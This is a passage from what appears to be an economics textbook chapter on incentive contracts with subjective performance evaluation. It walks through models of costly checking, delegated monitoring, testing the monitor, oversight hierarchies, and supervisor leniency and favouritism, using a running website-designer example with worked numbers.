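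When the agent has no useful opinion of his own work, the best contract in Lang's model pays a flat wage at every grade except the worst, where it uses a lottery. When the agent has an informed opinion, the lottery applies only if the two parties disagree. Honest parties then never face it, and the principal's costs are as low as if a court could verify performance. Arbitration with an uncertain outcome can serve as the lottery, and so can an option to buy. If the owner may buy the finished site at a fixed price but declines, the designer is left with a site whose resale value is uncertain.

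Lang suggests that his model helps to explain why so many employment contracts include pay that depends on luck, such as stock options. But this is weak evidence for the model, because stock options also help firms to keep staff, attract suitable applicants and save cash. The method does not work at all with the designer in the running example, who cares only about averages and so would value the coin toss at 100.

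### When a false report costs more than it saves

A principal can make her verdict more believable by giving reasons for it, if she could not plausibly justify a bad verdict on good work. Lang (2014), in *Communicating Subjective Evaluations*, imagines a consulting firm whose client has praised an analyst. The partners cannot convincingly tell the analyst that the client complained. In Lang's model, justifying a rating takes time and effort but prevents the principal from rating the work below its true level.

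Suppose properly explaining a bad verdict costs the website owner 3. The contract requires her to pay the designer 24 unless she gives him a bad report with reasons. If he states that she gave a bad report without reasons, she must pay the 24 to a third party instead. If she dislikes the site, she will spend 3 on reasons to save 24. If she likes it, she has no valid reasons to give, and a bad report without them saves her nothing. Her average cost is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so she keeps 20.2, and nobody has to burn money. However, the contract now relies on the designer's statement. After a bad report, he receives nothing whether or not he admits that she gave reasons, so a resentful designer could deny it without losing any money.

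With more than two grades, the principal in Lang's model justifies only poor ratings and pays everyone with a better rating the same high wage. Ratings therefore look lenient and show little distinction among good performers. Researchers usually attribute this pattern to managers' biases, but Lang shows that an optimal contract can also produce it. In that case, training managers to be stricter would be a mistake.

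Zábojník finds that the owner has another reason to be honest, because the agent learns about his own talent from her assessment. A designer who hears that he is talented may work harder on the next site. Suppose praise comes with a bonus of 24, and the extra effort is worth 30 to the owner if the designer is talented and 10 if he is not. She gains 6 by praising a talented designer and loses 14 by praising an untalented one, so she tells him the truth.

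This works only if ability makes effort more productive, which Zábojník mentions may not be true of jobs like cleaning. The second job also needs some verifiable measure of performance, because the owner has no reason to report honestly at the end. Without an informative measure, the evaluations can still be truthful, but they don't motivate anyone, because a confident designer has no more reason to work than a discouraged one. Even with a usable measure, the owner has to distort the reward for the second job to keep her first report honest. Feedback, which ruined the contract in Fuchs's model, is essential here because the agent learns from it how productive his future effort will be.

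Dismissal after a bad rating similarly keeps the principal honest, but Bester and Münster find that the timing matters. Suppose a good site is worth 60 to the owner and a poor one 20, and dismissing the designer saves her the bonus of 24 but loses her part of the site. Early on, when she would lose a third of the site's value, she would gain by dismissing even a good designer, since she would lose 20 and save 24. Once she would lose half the value, dismissing a good designer would lose her 30 and dismissing a poor one only 10, so she does better by reporting honestly in both cases. When the loss from dismissal grows over time, the principal in Bester and Münster's model therefore waits until it is large enough to make burning money unnecessary.

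A verifiable signal helps in their model even if the agent's wage does not depend on it, because the contract can make a bad report more costly to the principal when the signal contradicts it. Her profit rises with the signal's precision. In the relational contracts of Baker and colleagues, by contrast, a better signal can do harm, because a principal who breaks her word can then rely on the signal instead.

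## Getting someone to check when checking is costly

So far we have assumed that the owner can judge the site at no cost. In practice she might have to spend an afternoon going through its pages, or pay somebody who understands the code. Suppose this costs her 3. Most of the schemes that kept her honest now fail. MacLeod's contract makes her give up 24 whether her report is good or bad, so she has no reason to spend 3 on finding out which is accurate. The fixed prize fund and the lottery also work by making her indifferent between reports, so they fail too. Rahman notes in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, published in 2012) that such contracts break down however small the cost of checking.

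### If he is sure to work, nobody looks

This illustrative inspection game uses the running example's costs. The owner offers the designer a wage of 24, and making the effort costs him 12. While he is at work, she can spend 3 on a check that shows for certain whether he is making the effort. If the check shows that he is idle, he forfeits the wage. Otherwise he gets it, even if he did nothing.

If the owner were sure that the designer was working, she would not check, because a check would cost her 3 and save nothing. But if he were sure that she would not check, he would not work. In the only stable outcome, neither can predict the other. The owner checks half the time, so the designer expects 12 whether he works (24 − 12) or not (0.5 × 24). He is idle one time in eight, so a check saves her 24/8 = 3 on average, the same as it costs.

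How often the owner checks depends on how tiresome the designer finds effort, and how often he is idle depends on what checks cost her. If effort became more tiresome, she would check more often, but he would not be idle more often. If checks became cheaper, he would be idle less often, but she would not check more often.

The owner keeps 7/8 × 40 − 24 = 11 on average. If she could promise to check half the time, he would always work, and she would keep 40 − 24 − 1.5 = 14.5. *Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) gives two reasons why she cannot promise this. The value of a check may depend on how carefully she looks, which nobody else can see. Good checking is also often random, and neither an agent nor a court can easily tell whether she followed the agreed odds. Many real contracts therefore allow the employer to check but do not say how often.

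The owner can also choose a wage other than 24. A higher wage makes the designer idle less often, because the owner saves more by catching him, but she has to pay it. Strausz finds that the best wage is the square root of the product of the checking cost and the value of effort, or the agent's cost of effort if that is higher. Here the square root of 3 × 40 is about 11, which is less than the designer's cost of 12, so the best wage is 12. The owner then checks every time, the designer is idle one time in four, and she keeps 0.75 × 40 − 12 = 18. If she could make a binding promise to check every time, she would keep 40 − 12 − 3 = 25. The incentive gap is therefore 7, even though a check can reveal the designer's effort perfectly and a court would accept the proof.

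Waiting to see how the site does before deciding whether to check can cost the owner more than checking while the designer works. Suppose careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds half the time, though neither party can prove success in court, and effort still adds 40 on average. If the site fails, she knows he was idle and will spend 3 to prove it, but if it succeeds, she has little reason to check. She therefore catches an idle designer only half the time, and must pay a wage of 24 to make him work. Checking while he works costs her only 22, which is the wage of 12 plus the 10 she loses because he is idle one time in four. If careless work succeeded only one time in ten, waiting would be better, since a wage of 13.3 would be enough to make him work. Strausz attributes the disadvantage of waiting to the steeper incentives it requires.

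### A bounty larger than the saving

Now suppose the owner hires a supervisor who can make the check at the same cost, and offers 60 for proof that the designer was idle. The supervisor will check if the designer is idle at least 3/60 of the time, or one time in twenty. The owner could not give herself this incentive, because she would be paying the bounty to herself and would gain only the wage she saves when she catches the designer.

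| Who checks | Wage | Designer idle | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, with a binding promise | 24 | never | 14.5 |
| Owner, without one | 24 | 1 in 8 | 11 |
| Supervisor with a bounty of 60 | 24 | 1 in 20 | 13.1 |
| Owner, with a binding promise | 12 | never | 25 |
| Owner, without one | 12 | 1 in 4 | 18 |
| Supervisor with a bounty of 60 | 12 | 1 in 20 | 23.6 |

The bounties cost the owner no more than the checks would have. At a wage of 24, for example, the supervisor checks half the time and finds an idle designer in one check out of twenty, so the owner pays an average bounty of 0.5 × 0.05 × 60 = 1.5. With a bounty of 24, the supervisor would behave exactly as the owner does, and the owner would again keep 11.

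*Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) proves that a principal can profit from delegating monitoring even when she and the supervisor have identical monitoring technologies, whatever either of them sees is private, and commitment to monitoring is impossible. One of the two reasons is the incentive effect, which means that delegation lets her regulate incentives better. In the table, she can set the supervisor's reason to look separately from the designer's reason to work.

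The other is the commitment effect, which means that delegation lets her commit to wage structures that would not be credible if she did the checking. For instance, suppose a check can also produce proof of good work, and the contract pays the designer 120 if such proof turns up and nothing otherwise. If somebody checks one site in ten, he can expect 12 and is willing to work. An owner who did the checking herself would be spending 3 to discover that she owed 120, so she would never look, and she would hide any proof she came across. A supervisor who earns a fee of 3 for each proof loses nothing by looking or by handing it over. The designer then works every time, and the owner keeps 40 − 12 − 0.3 = 27.7. (Proof of good work also raises the benchmark, from 25 to almost 28, because an owner who could bind herself to check would use the same contract.)

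Side deals threaten this kind of contract. A designer who has done good work would gladly share the 120 with a supervisor who agreed to check his site every time, and the owner would then owe 120 for every site. Strausz finds that collusion caps rewards, which limits the commitment effect, but that delegation stays profitable because of the incentive effect. In the example, the owner could cut the reward for proven good work to 12, on the assumption that the supervisor will check every site. She would then keep 40 − 12 − 3 = 25, still more than the 18 she keeps by checking herself.

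### Other substitutes for a promise

Tax authorities face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A government wants to threaten enough audits to keep taxpayers honest, but once honest returns arrive, auditing them wastes money. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as if it could commit fully when it gives a manager authority over audit policy and ties the manager's pay to aggregate figures that the public can observe. It does worse if it keeps the authority and commits directly to the same figures. Since both arrangements use the same figures, the gain must come from delegating the decision rather than from better information.

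*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal who audits the agent herself. The agent knows his production cost, which may be high or low, and is tempted to overstate it. The usual remedy is to order less from an agent who reports a high cost, so that lying earns him less. Khalil finds that when the principal cannot commit to auditing in advance, she instead asks the high-cost agent to produce more than she would if she knew his cost. She also audits more often than a principal who can commit. The agent earns no rent from his private information, but the principal must tolerate some dishonest reports, since without them she would have no reason to audit.

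Mistaken accusations complicate the case for a supervisor. Suppose a check wrongly finds a hard-working designer idle one time in ten. A supervisor offered a bounty of 30 then earns 3 per check on average even if the designer always works, so checking is worthwhile even if the designer is never idle. At a wage of 24, the owner would save only 2.4 on average from the same check, and would not make it. Olivella (1995), in *Information Structures and the Delegation of Monitoring*, shows that these false positives worsen the commitment problem when the owner does the monitoring, so much that workers may shirk even if monitoring is free. Yet in the same model, delegation can solve the problem completely only if false positives occur, which means that some people who worked lose their wages.

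A mediator can also help without checking anything. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich 2017), the agent reports his information to a mediator, who picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much she learns before she decides whether to audit. This generally works better for her than offering the agent a menu of contracts.

### Who makes the supervisor look?

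A bounty for reporting idleness works only if the supervisor has to prove that the worker was idle. Rahman points out that the monitor in Strausz's 1997 model has hard evidence and cannot misreport it. If an opinion is enough, a supervisor offered a bounty of 60 will report idleness without checking. A supervisor rewarded for reporting good work will likewise report good work without checking, and one on a fixed salary has no reason to check.

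Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, asked who will monitor the monitor. When people work as a team, each gets only a share of what his own effort adds, so he does too little. A monitor could stop this, but might be lazy too. They proposed making the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. A supervisor of the website project would then buy it from the owner for a fixed sum and keep its value minus the designer's pay.

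A supervisor who is the residual claimant wants good work but now also has to pay the designer's reward, which creates the same problem the owner had. Once the designer has made the effort, the supervisor would only lose by confirming it. Rahman makes this objection and adds that it assumes the two will not work together again. In a lasting relationship, a residual claimant who cheats can lose a good worker, as the owner could in the relational contract. Alchian and Demsetz's answer is therefore more convincing for a workshop with a permanent staff than for a single job.

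Rahman proposes to test the monitor instead. A restaurant owner called Ann hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. On some nights she secretly takes money from the till and pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights she pays him only if he reports none. He can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money. Real organisations use similar tests. The American airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, includes images whose quality is already known.

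Rahman's main example, in which Robinson monitors Friday's work, applies directly to the website. The owner asks the designer to be idle one time in twenty. She asks the supervisor to check one site in five, without revealing what she told the designer. For those sites, the supervisor earns 3.16 for correctly reporting effort, 60 for correctly reporting idleness and nothing for a wrong report. Checking earns the supervisor 0.95 × 3.16 + 0.05 × 60 = 6 on average, or 3 after subtracting the 3 that the check costs. Always guessing "effort" earns 0.95 × 3.16 = 3, and always guessing "idle" earns 0.05 × 60 = 3. Guessing is therefore no better than checking, and slightly larger rewards would make checking better. The designer earns 60 if the owner asked him to work and the supervisor confirms that he did. A designer who works when asked is checked one time in five, so he earns 12 on average, which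 covers his effort.

The owner keeps 25.4, and she can do better by testing less often and paying more:

| Owner asks for idleness | Sites checked | Largest reward | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 60 | 25.4 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 600 | 27.7 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 6,000 | 27.97 |

She can get as close as she likes to an ideal outcome in which the designer always works, nobody spends anything on checks and she keeps 28. She can't reach it, because if she never asked for idleness, the supervisor would report effort without looking. Rahman calls such an outcome virtually enforceable, meaning that contracts can bring people's behaviour arbitrarily close to it.

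Rahman's general theorem gives the condition under which this is possible. A departure from instructions is detectable if, for some set of instructions to everyone, it changes the probabilities of the reports that the principal receives. An outcome is virtually enforceable, whatever the parties' preferences, if and only if every departure from the instructions that make up that outcome is detectable. The behaviour that exposes the departure need not be part of the outcome and can be very rare, like the occasional check in the example. The condition fails if Friday can play solitaire in a way that looks exactly like work to Robinson, because no reward based on Robinson's reports can then discourage it. The same problem arises if a designer can pass off an old template as careful work.

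The theorem avoids an endless chain of monitors for monitors because it does not require every departure by the monitor to be detectable. Suppose Robinson has a lazier way of checking that changes none of the report probabilities. This method must expose Friday's idleness just as well as the proper one, so the principal can let him use it. If an even lazier method is equally hard to detect, the same argument applies. Robinson has only a finite number of methods, so this process must end.

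The scheme has practical weaknesses. If no reward may exceed 60, the owner cannot go beyond the first row of the table. Asking for idleness also wastes work, although Rahman suggests that the principal could instead ask for something harmless, such as a change in the colour of the worker's socks. For the website, this might be a small planted error that the supervisor could find only by doing the rest of the check. Collusion is a greater danger, because the designer could reveal the owner's instructions to the supervisor. Finally, someone other than the supervisor has to give the secret instructions and pay the rewards, so the scheme cannot work for an owner who wants to do everything herself.

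### When one overseer is worse than none

Public bodies can seldom offer large bounties. Voters can keep or remove a government, and ministers can keep or dismiss the officials below them, but they may have no finer way to reward or punish. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, study such a chain. An agent decides how hard to work on a policy, knowing whether conditions are good or bad. Each overseer can investigate the conditions and the agent's effort, at a personal cost, and then keeps or fires the person directly below. The principal at the top, who might represent the voters, sees only whether the policy succeeded and who fired whom.

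Suppose hard work succeeds 70% of the time in good conditions and 40% of the time in bad ones, while slack work succeeds less than half the time in either. With no overseer, the principal keeps the agent only if the policy succeeds, so an agent who values the job enough will work hard in any conditions.

Adding one overseer can make matters worse. The overseer will pay for an investigation only if the findings help him keep his own job. The principal therefore has to judge him by whether he keeps agents whose policies succeed and fires those whose policies fail. In bad conditions, even a hard-working agent will probably fail, so the overseer fires him. The agent foresees this, so in this example he works hard only in good conditions, however much the principal pays him or the overseer.

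Adding a senior overseer can solve this problem. The principal judges the senior overseer by whether the decision to keep or fire the junior overseer fits the outcome, and ignores whether the junior overseer kept or fired the agent. The senior overseer therefore investigates whether success is likely, which is easier if the junior overseer has investigated too. The senior overseer keeps the junior overseer only after finding that the agent worked hard and conditions are good. This gives the junior overseer a reason to investigate. Because his job no longer depends on whether he keeps or fires the agent, he can also reward effort when conditions are bad.

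Two overseers can be better than none if the agent would otherwise slack in bad conditions, or in both good and bad. He must also value the job enough that the junior overseer's chance of catching him makes hard work worthwhile. Landa and Le Bihan show that no number of overseers can increase his effort if he would work hard in both conditions anyway. Overseers also don't help, however many there are, if success or failure is so likely that they can guess the outcome without looking. If they learn the outcome before they give their verdicts, none of them investigates. The solution with two overseers is also fragile. The junior one rewards effort only because he is indifferent about the agent's fate, which is the same weakness that Bhaskar and colleagues found in Levin's scheme. He also loses his job whenever conditions are bad, however well he did it.

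### Why authority should run downward

In a research group or a software team, the people best able to judge someone's work are often colleagues who learn what they need to know by doing related tasks. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, ask who should judge whom in such a team. They require a contract under which hard work is the only behaviour consistent with everyone being rational and expecting the others to be rational too. Many contracts fail this test because they also permit an outcome in which everyone shirks.

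Suppose a lead scientist knows the answer to one yes-or-no question and has two researchers, Ada and Ben, working on related questions. Finding an answer costs each researcher 12. The correct answers to Ada's and the lead's questions agree 90% of the time, as do those to Ben's and Ada's. The correct answers to Ben's and the lead's questions agree only 82% of the time. A made-up answer has a 50% chance of matching any one of the others.

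If the lead pays Ada a bonus for matching the lead's own answer, the bonus must be at least 12/(0.9 − 0.5) = 30, which costs 0.9 × 30 = 27 on average. The table compares four ways of judging the pair.

| Who judges Ada | Who judges Ben | Ada's average pay | Ben's average pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Lead | 27 | 30.75 | 57.75 |
| Lead and Ben | Lead | 24.3 | 30.75 | 55.05 |
| Lead | Ada | 27 | 27 | 54 |
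| Lead and Ben | Ada | 24.3 | 27 | 51.3 |

The last arrangement is the cheapest because Ada earns her bonus only if she matches both the lead and Ben, which is stronger evidence that she worked. But Ada and Ben's incentives to work now depend on each other's work. If each expects the other to write "yes" without investigating, both will do it. Ben then gets his bonus of 30 for certain, and Ada gets hers whenever the lead's answer happens to be yes. If Ada investigated instead, she would match both only 45% of the time and would earn 1.5 after the cost of her effort, compared with 15 for writing "yes" without investigating.

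When the lead alone judges Ada, she has a reason to work whatever Ben does. Ben knows this, so he can expect a real answer from her, and he works too, provided the bonuses are slightly above the minimum. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract of this secure kind always forms a chain. The principal judges the agent whose task the principal can assess most easily, that agent's report helps decide the next agent's pay, and so on. In the example, ruling out the circular arrangement costs 2.7.

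The chain also distorts the principal's choice of tasks. Agents are cheaper to motivate when their tasks are close to the principal's expertise, so the principal keeps the team's work too close to familiar ground and explores too little. Ichihashi and colleagues find that confidential assignments can almost remove this distortion. The principal usually spreads the agents across different tasks, but occasionally gives some of them the same task or closely related ones and pays a large bonus if their answers agree. Each agent knows only his or her own task, so nobody can rule out that a colleague can check the answer. As these tests become rarer and the bonuses larger, the average cost of incentives falls towards its minimum, much as it does when Rahman's principal secretly asks a worker to be idle.

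## Leniency and bias when the assessor does not pay

Suppose the website owner stops judging the site herself and hires a supervisor, who can tell good sites from bad at no cost and earns the same fee whatever the report. The owner still pays the designer's bonus. The supervisor saves nothing by giving a bad report, and so lacks the motive that ruined the designer's incentives when the owner judged. If the supervisor is honest, the owner keeps 20.8, less the fee, without burning money or waiting for repeat business.

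But a fixed fee gives supervisors no financial reason to be honest either, so the report depends on their other motives. A supervisor who likes the designer, or hates giving bad news, may approve poor sites. One whose career depends on good sites may want the designer to have the strongest possible incentives, since the owner pays for them. A supervisor may also care mainly about one part of the work, such as elegant code, and approve a site only if the designer put that first.

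Even mild leniency is expensive for the owner. If the supervisor approves one bad site in five, the designer gets his bonus with probability 0.84 if he works and 0.44 if he does not. The difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, so the bonus must rise from 24 to 30. The owner then pays 25.2 on average and keeps 14.8, less than the 16 she could keep by judging the site herself and burning money after bad reports. She keeps the same amount under both arrangements when the supervisor approves one bad site in six.

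Harshness does much less damage in this example. If the supervisor rejects one good site in five, the bonus also rises to 30, but the designer receives it less often, so his average pay stays at 19.2.

### Strong incentives at someone else's expense

*Agency in Hierarchies* (Castro-Pires, 2023) studies a manager who feels no kindness toward her worker and only wants him to work. In its example, a retail chain's headquarters sees each shop's sales, but only the shop's manager sees how hard the salesperson tries. His pay can depend on both the sales and the manager's rating. Effort is harder for him on some occasions than others, so a stronger incentive always makes him more likely to work. The manager tells him how she will rate him before he decides whether to work.

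If headquarters paid the manager more for one rating than for another, she would always give the better-paid one, so her pay cannot depend on the rating she gives. MacLeod's principal had to burn money to become indifferent between ratings, but the manager is already indifferent because she does not pay the bonus. She does gain when the salesperson works, since higher sales help her career. She therefore rates in whatever way makes effort most worthwhile for him and ignores what this costs the firm.

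Rating in this way uses only the best-paid and worst-paid grades. To see why, suppose the website supervisor can find a site excellent, decent or poor:

| Supervisor's opinion | Chance with effort | Chance without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Decent | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Paying the designer more when the supervisor holds a given opinion of the site strengthens the designer's incentive to work if effort makes that opinion more likely, and weakens it otherwise. The supervisor therefore gives the top grade to both excellent and decent sites and the bottom grade to poor ones, and would not use a middle grade.

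The owner would rather pay the bonus only for excellent sites, which are the strongest evidence of effort. A bonus of 12/0.35 = 34.3 would then be enough, and would cost her 13.7 on average when the designer works. But the supervisor would call decent sites excellent too, which would double the average cost to 27.4. Knowing this, the owner cuts the bonus to 24 and pays 19.2 on average, the same as when the only grades were good and bad, so she gains nothing from the extra grades.

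The owner would do better if the supervisor saw less. Suppose the supervisor can find out only whether the site passes a test that excellent sites pass and all others fail. A site is more likely to fail without effort (0.95) than with it (0.6), so she gives every failing site the bottom grade. The owner can then go back to the bonus of 34.3, which cuts the owner's average cost from 19.2 to 13.7.

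Castro-Pires proves that the principal can gain from a less informed manager for a related reason, the worker's dislike of risk. The manager in his model is more lenient when sales are high. In the example, if a visitor counter registers success with probability 0.8 after effort and 0.4 without, the supervisor approves a decent site that drew the visitors and rejects one that did not. The worker therefore tends to get his bonus when his sales commission is already high and he values extra money least. If the manager cannot tell a terrible performance from a merely bad one, she marks down both even when sales are high. If she cannot tell the best performances from merely good ones, she is more generous when sales are low. Both changes make the worker's pay less risky, so the firm can pay him less. A manager who saw effort perfectly would be better still, because she and the firm would then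 agree on every rating.

When an objective measure such as sales figures is very informative, the supervisor's ratings become worthless because they only repeat it. For example, if a visitor counter registers success with probability 0.95 when the agent makes an effort and 0.05 when he doesn't, the supervisor approves every site that draws the visitors and rejects the rest, whatever she thinks of them.

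The argument depends on how the manager behaves when she is indifferent. Once the work is finished, no rating benefits her more than another, and Castro-Pires assumes that she sticks to the policy she announced. Under the usual convention that an indifferent party does what the principal wants, she would report truthfully and the firm would lose nothing. But a tiny payment could not make her report truthfully, because she would always give whichever rating earned it. Some managers do seem to want stronger incentives for their subordinates than their firms do. Castro-Pires cites a 2015 study by Benson, who found sales managers moving sales between periods and changing targets to create such incentives.

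Alchian and Demsetz advised making the monitor the owner. Their advice suits cases where the difficulty is getting the monitor to look, since they assumed that performance was verifiable once somebody had measured it. But Castro-Pires concludes from the model that separating monitoring from ownership is beneficial when the monitor already has the information and only has to report it honestly.

### A reviewer of unknown kindness

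In *Delegating performance evaluation*, Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020) study leniency that comes from kindness. The reviewer sees how hard each of several agents works, and cares about the principal's profit plus θ times the agents' total well-being. Only the reviewer knows θ. They assume the principal cannot tie the reviewer's pay to the verdict, because correcting for leniency would mean paying more for harsher reviews, which people usually consider a conflict of interest and is sometimes illegal.

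If the principal knew θ, she could often write a contract that kept the reviewer honest. Suppose two designers each need 12 to cover their effort, and the reviewer is known to care only about profit. The owner can promise 12 to each if the reviewer reports that both worked, and 24 to the worker and nothing to the idler if the reviewer reports that only one did. Both verdicts cost the owner 24, so the reviewer has no reason to lie. But if the designers dislike risk, 12 each makes them better off in total than 24 for one and nothing for the other. A reviewer with even slight sympathy for them will then always report that both worked. If the owner knew how kind the reviewer was, she could restore honesty by changing the 24 to a sum that made the two verdicts equally attractive to the reviewer, but that sum would be right for only one value of θ.

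When θ is unknown, suppose one verdict leads to total pay *T* and total well-being *U*, and another to *T′* and *U′*. The reviewer is indifferent between them if

−*T* + θ*U* = −*T′* + θ*U′*

This can hold for a whole range of θ only if *T* = *T′* and *U* = *U′*. The verdict therefore cannot change the total the agents receive or their total well-being. Letina and colleagues also prove that the principal gains nothing by offering a menu from which kind and strict reviewers would choose different options.

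A contest meets both conditions because the prizes are fixed and the reviewer decides only who gets which. The fixed prize fund that Malcomson proposed to stop a paying principal from under-reporting performance therefore also stops a kind reviewer from over-reporting it.

The best contest gives equal prizes to all the agents but one, who gets nothing. The zero prize punishes idleness. Raising it would weaken incentives, because an idler is certain to receive it and a hard worker receives it only occasionally. Making the other prizes equal minimizes the risk to hard workers.

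To put numbers on this, suppose that each designer values money at its square root and would work for a sure 12. If there are five designers and only the best gets a prize, the prize must be 300, or 60 per designer. If only the worst goes without, four prizes of 18.8 are enough, or 15 per designer. The burden of the empty prize shrinks as the group grows:

| Designers | Prize for all but one | Average cost per designer | Extra cost compared with a sure 12 |
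|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 0.6 |

Designers who did not mind risk would cost 12 each, whatever the size of the group. Letina and colleagues prove that the contest is fully efficient only in this case. Somebody must receive the empty prize even when everyone has worked, and people who dislike risk want compensation for the chance of receiving it.

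### A team in which everyone performs well

Contests of this kind resemble forced ranking, in which a firm requires managers to place some employees at the bottom. Critics call this absurd when everyone on a team is excellent. Letina and colleagues quote a management adviser who said it creates a "stupid world where [great] people are punished".

In the example with five designers, one of them, chosen by lot, gets nothing even if all five work hard. If the owner let the reviewer pay everyone in that case, a kind reviewer would also pay everyone when all five were idle, and none would have a reason to work. Letina and colleagues therefore regard the undeserved punishment as necessary. It is unfair to whoever gets nothing, though in a team of five it costs the owner only 3 per designer.

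However, the contest needs a limit on how much effort it rewards. If the least productive designer always lost, each would try to do slightly more than the others, and no level of effort would be stable. Letina and colleagues solve this by setting a standard and choosing the loser by lot if everyone meets it. Nobody gains by exceeding the standard, and anyone who falls short alone is certain to lose. As long as the reviewer applies the rules, the only equilibrium is for all the designers to work exactly to the standard.

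Castro-Pires reaches a different conclusion about forced ranking, because the manager in his model wants effort. If she is very well informed, rating each worker separately is better, since a ranking hides whether the whole team did well or badly. If her information is poor compared with the sales figures, her separate ratings only repeat those figures, while a ranking at least shows which workers she thinks are better. Whether a firm should force a ranking on a team of stars therefore depends on why it distrusts the manager. The firm can let a well-informed manager who wants results rate them all highly, but it cannot rely on such ratings from a manager who may simply be kind.

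A ranking also does little to prevent favouritism, because the reviewer can still choose who loses. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarises a study of a firm that fixed the distribution of ratings. Employees who had worked longer with their supervisor received higher ratings, and those with a larger age difference from their supervisor received lower ones. Letina and colleagues suggest hiding from the reviewer, where possible, who did which piece of work.

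### Charging for favours

Unlike Letina and colleagues, Prendergast and Topel (1996, *Favoritism in Organizations*) let the firm fine the supervisor for biased ratings. The supervisor values each unit of the worker's pay at *k*, which is positive for a favourite and negative for someone the supervisor dislikes. The firm also gets its own noisy measure of the worker's performance. If the rating differs from that measure by *g* points, the supervisor pays a fine of ½*fg*².

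If each rating point adds *t* to the worker's pay, the supervisor shifts the rating by *kt*/*f* points. For example, with *k* = 0.3, *t* = 2 and *f* = 0.2, a favourite gets 3 extra points. Doubling the pay per point doubles the bias, and doubling the fine halves it. Prendergast and Topel cite research on US Navy supervisors, who distorted ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

Supervisors enjoy the power to help or hurt people and will accept lower pay in exchange for it, so the firm should not simply set the fine as high as it can. The 3 extra points are worth 1.8 to the supervisor and add 0.9 to the average fine. Prendergast and Topel prove that if the firm can set the best fine for favouritism, and the only harm is the extra risk to workers, it should give workers the same incentives as if favouritism did not exist. The firm has to pay workers more for bearing the risk, but it recovers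 more than that from the supervisors.

Castro-Pires shows that a manager's pay cannot depend on the rating she gives, which seems to contradict Prendergast and Topel's model. The results differ because the manager of the shop has already seen the sales when she gives the rating, so she can work out what each rating would earn her, whereas Prendergast and Topel's supervisor cannot see the firm's performance measure and has to guess it.

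Fines for bias can compress ratings even if the supervisor has no favourites, because the supervisor guesses what the firm believes and moves each rating towards that guess. If half the variation in the supervisor's observations comes from talent and half from error, a worker who seems 10 points better than expected gets a rating only 5 points above expectations.

The market for favours also fails in two realistic cases. In the first, the supervisor dislikes risk and objects to fines that depend partly on errors in the firm's measure. In the second, the fine must both price favours and make the supervisor observe carefully, and a single amount may be wrong for both purposes. When favouritism does more harm than good, the firm should weaken incentive pay and rely more on facts the supervisor cannot distort, such as seniority, even though this discards useful information. Prendergast and Topel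 mention a major American economics department that gave tenure for six refereed articles, at least one in a top-five journal, and largely ignored colleagues' opinions of the research. Such practices were allegedly a response to earlier favouritism.

### Steering the work

A supervisor who has no favourites among her staff can still use ratings to get the work she prefers. In *Biased Supervision*, Delfgaauw and Souverijn (2016) imagine a shop manager who belongs to the local community and cares about the shop's reputation for service. The chain that owns the shop values service and sales equally. If the salesman's bonus depends on the manager's opinion, she can demand that he spend most of his effort on service. If it depends on his sales figures, he will neglect service.

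In their model, one unit of effort on each task is ideal. The table applies their formulas to a manager who gives service four times the weight of sales and to sales figures with the opposite bias. It assumes that she always sees the salesman's effort and that he cannot manipulate the figures.

| What the bonus depends on | Effort on service | Effort on sales | Bonus | Chain keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
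| Effort itself, if it were verifiable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The manager's opinion | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The sales figures | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A biased manager does exactly as much harm as an equally biased measure, and in both cases the chain responds by offering a smaller bonus. The chain can remove the distortion by paying the bonus only if the salesman meets a sales target and gets a good report from the manager. The target keeps the manager from demanding too little selling, and the salesman can't neglect service because he needs her good report.

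This fails if the manager and the figures are biased towards the same task and she is the more biased. If the figures also favoured service, but only by three to two, the chain could do no better than a three-to-two split. If both measures were verifiable, it could correct the imbalance by paying the salesman less when the more biased one was high. But here the more biased measure is the manager's report, so a good report would lower his pay, and she would respond by threatening to give him one.

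The combination also breaks down if the manager sees effort much less reliably than the figures record it, because the salesman can then ignore her instructions, or much more reliably, because she can then ignore the target. Delfgaauw and Souverijn use the model to compare specialist managers, who see more but may have stronger professional preferences, with generalists. Better figures usually favour the specialist, because they limit the harm from her bias.

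### What ratings look like

In practice, ratings cluster on a few grades. *Subjective performance evaluations and employee careers* (Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel, 2017) reviews ratings from several firms, whereas earlier studies each covered one. Castro-Pires reports that, in this review, ratings in every firm were concentrated on a few points of the scale, often only two. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2020) studies a Scandinavian service company where two of the five grades accounted for over 90% of ratings.

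Castro-Pires counts a 1992 study by Bretz and colleagues as support for his model, but the support is weak. The study found that most organisations had five grades but often used only the top three, and that two-thirds of employees were in the top two. The model implies that managers use both the best-paid and worst-paid grades. Managers' kindness better explains why the bottom grades often go unused. The findings are compatible with the model only if several grades lead to the same pay, since its result concerns pay levels rather than grade labels.

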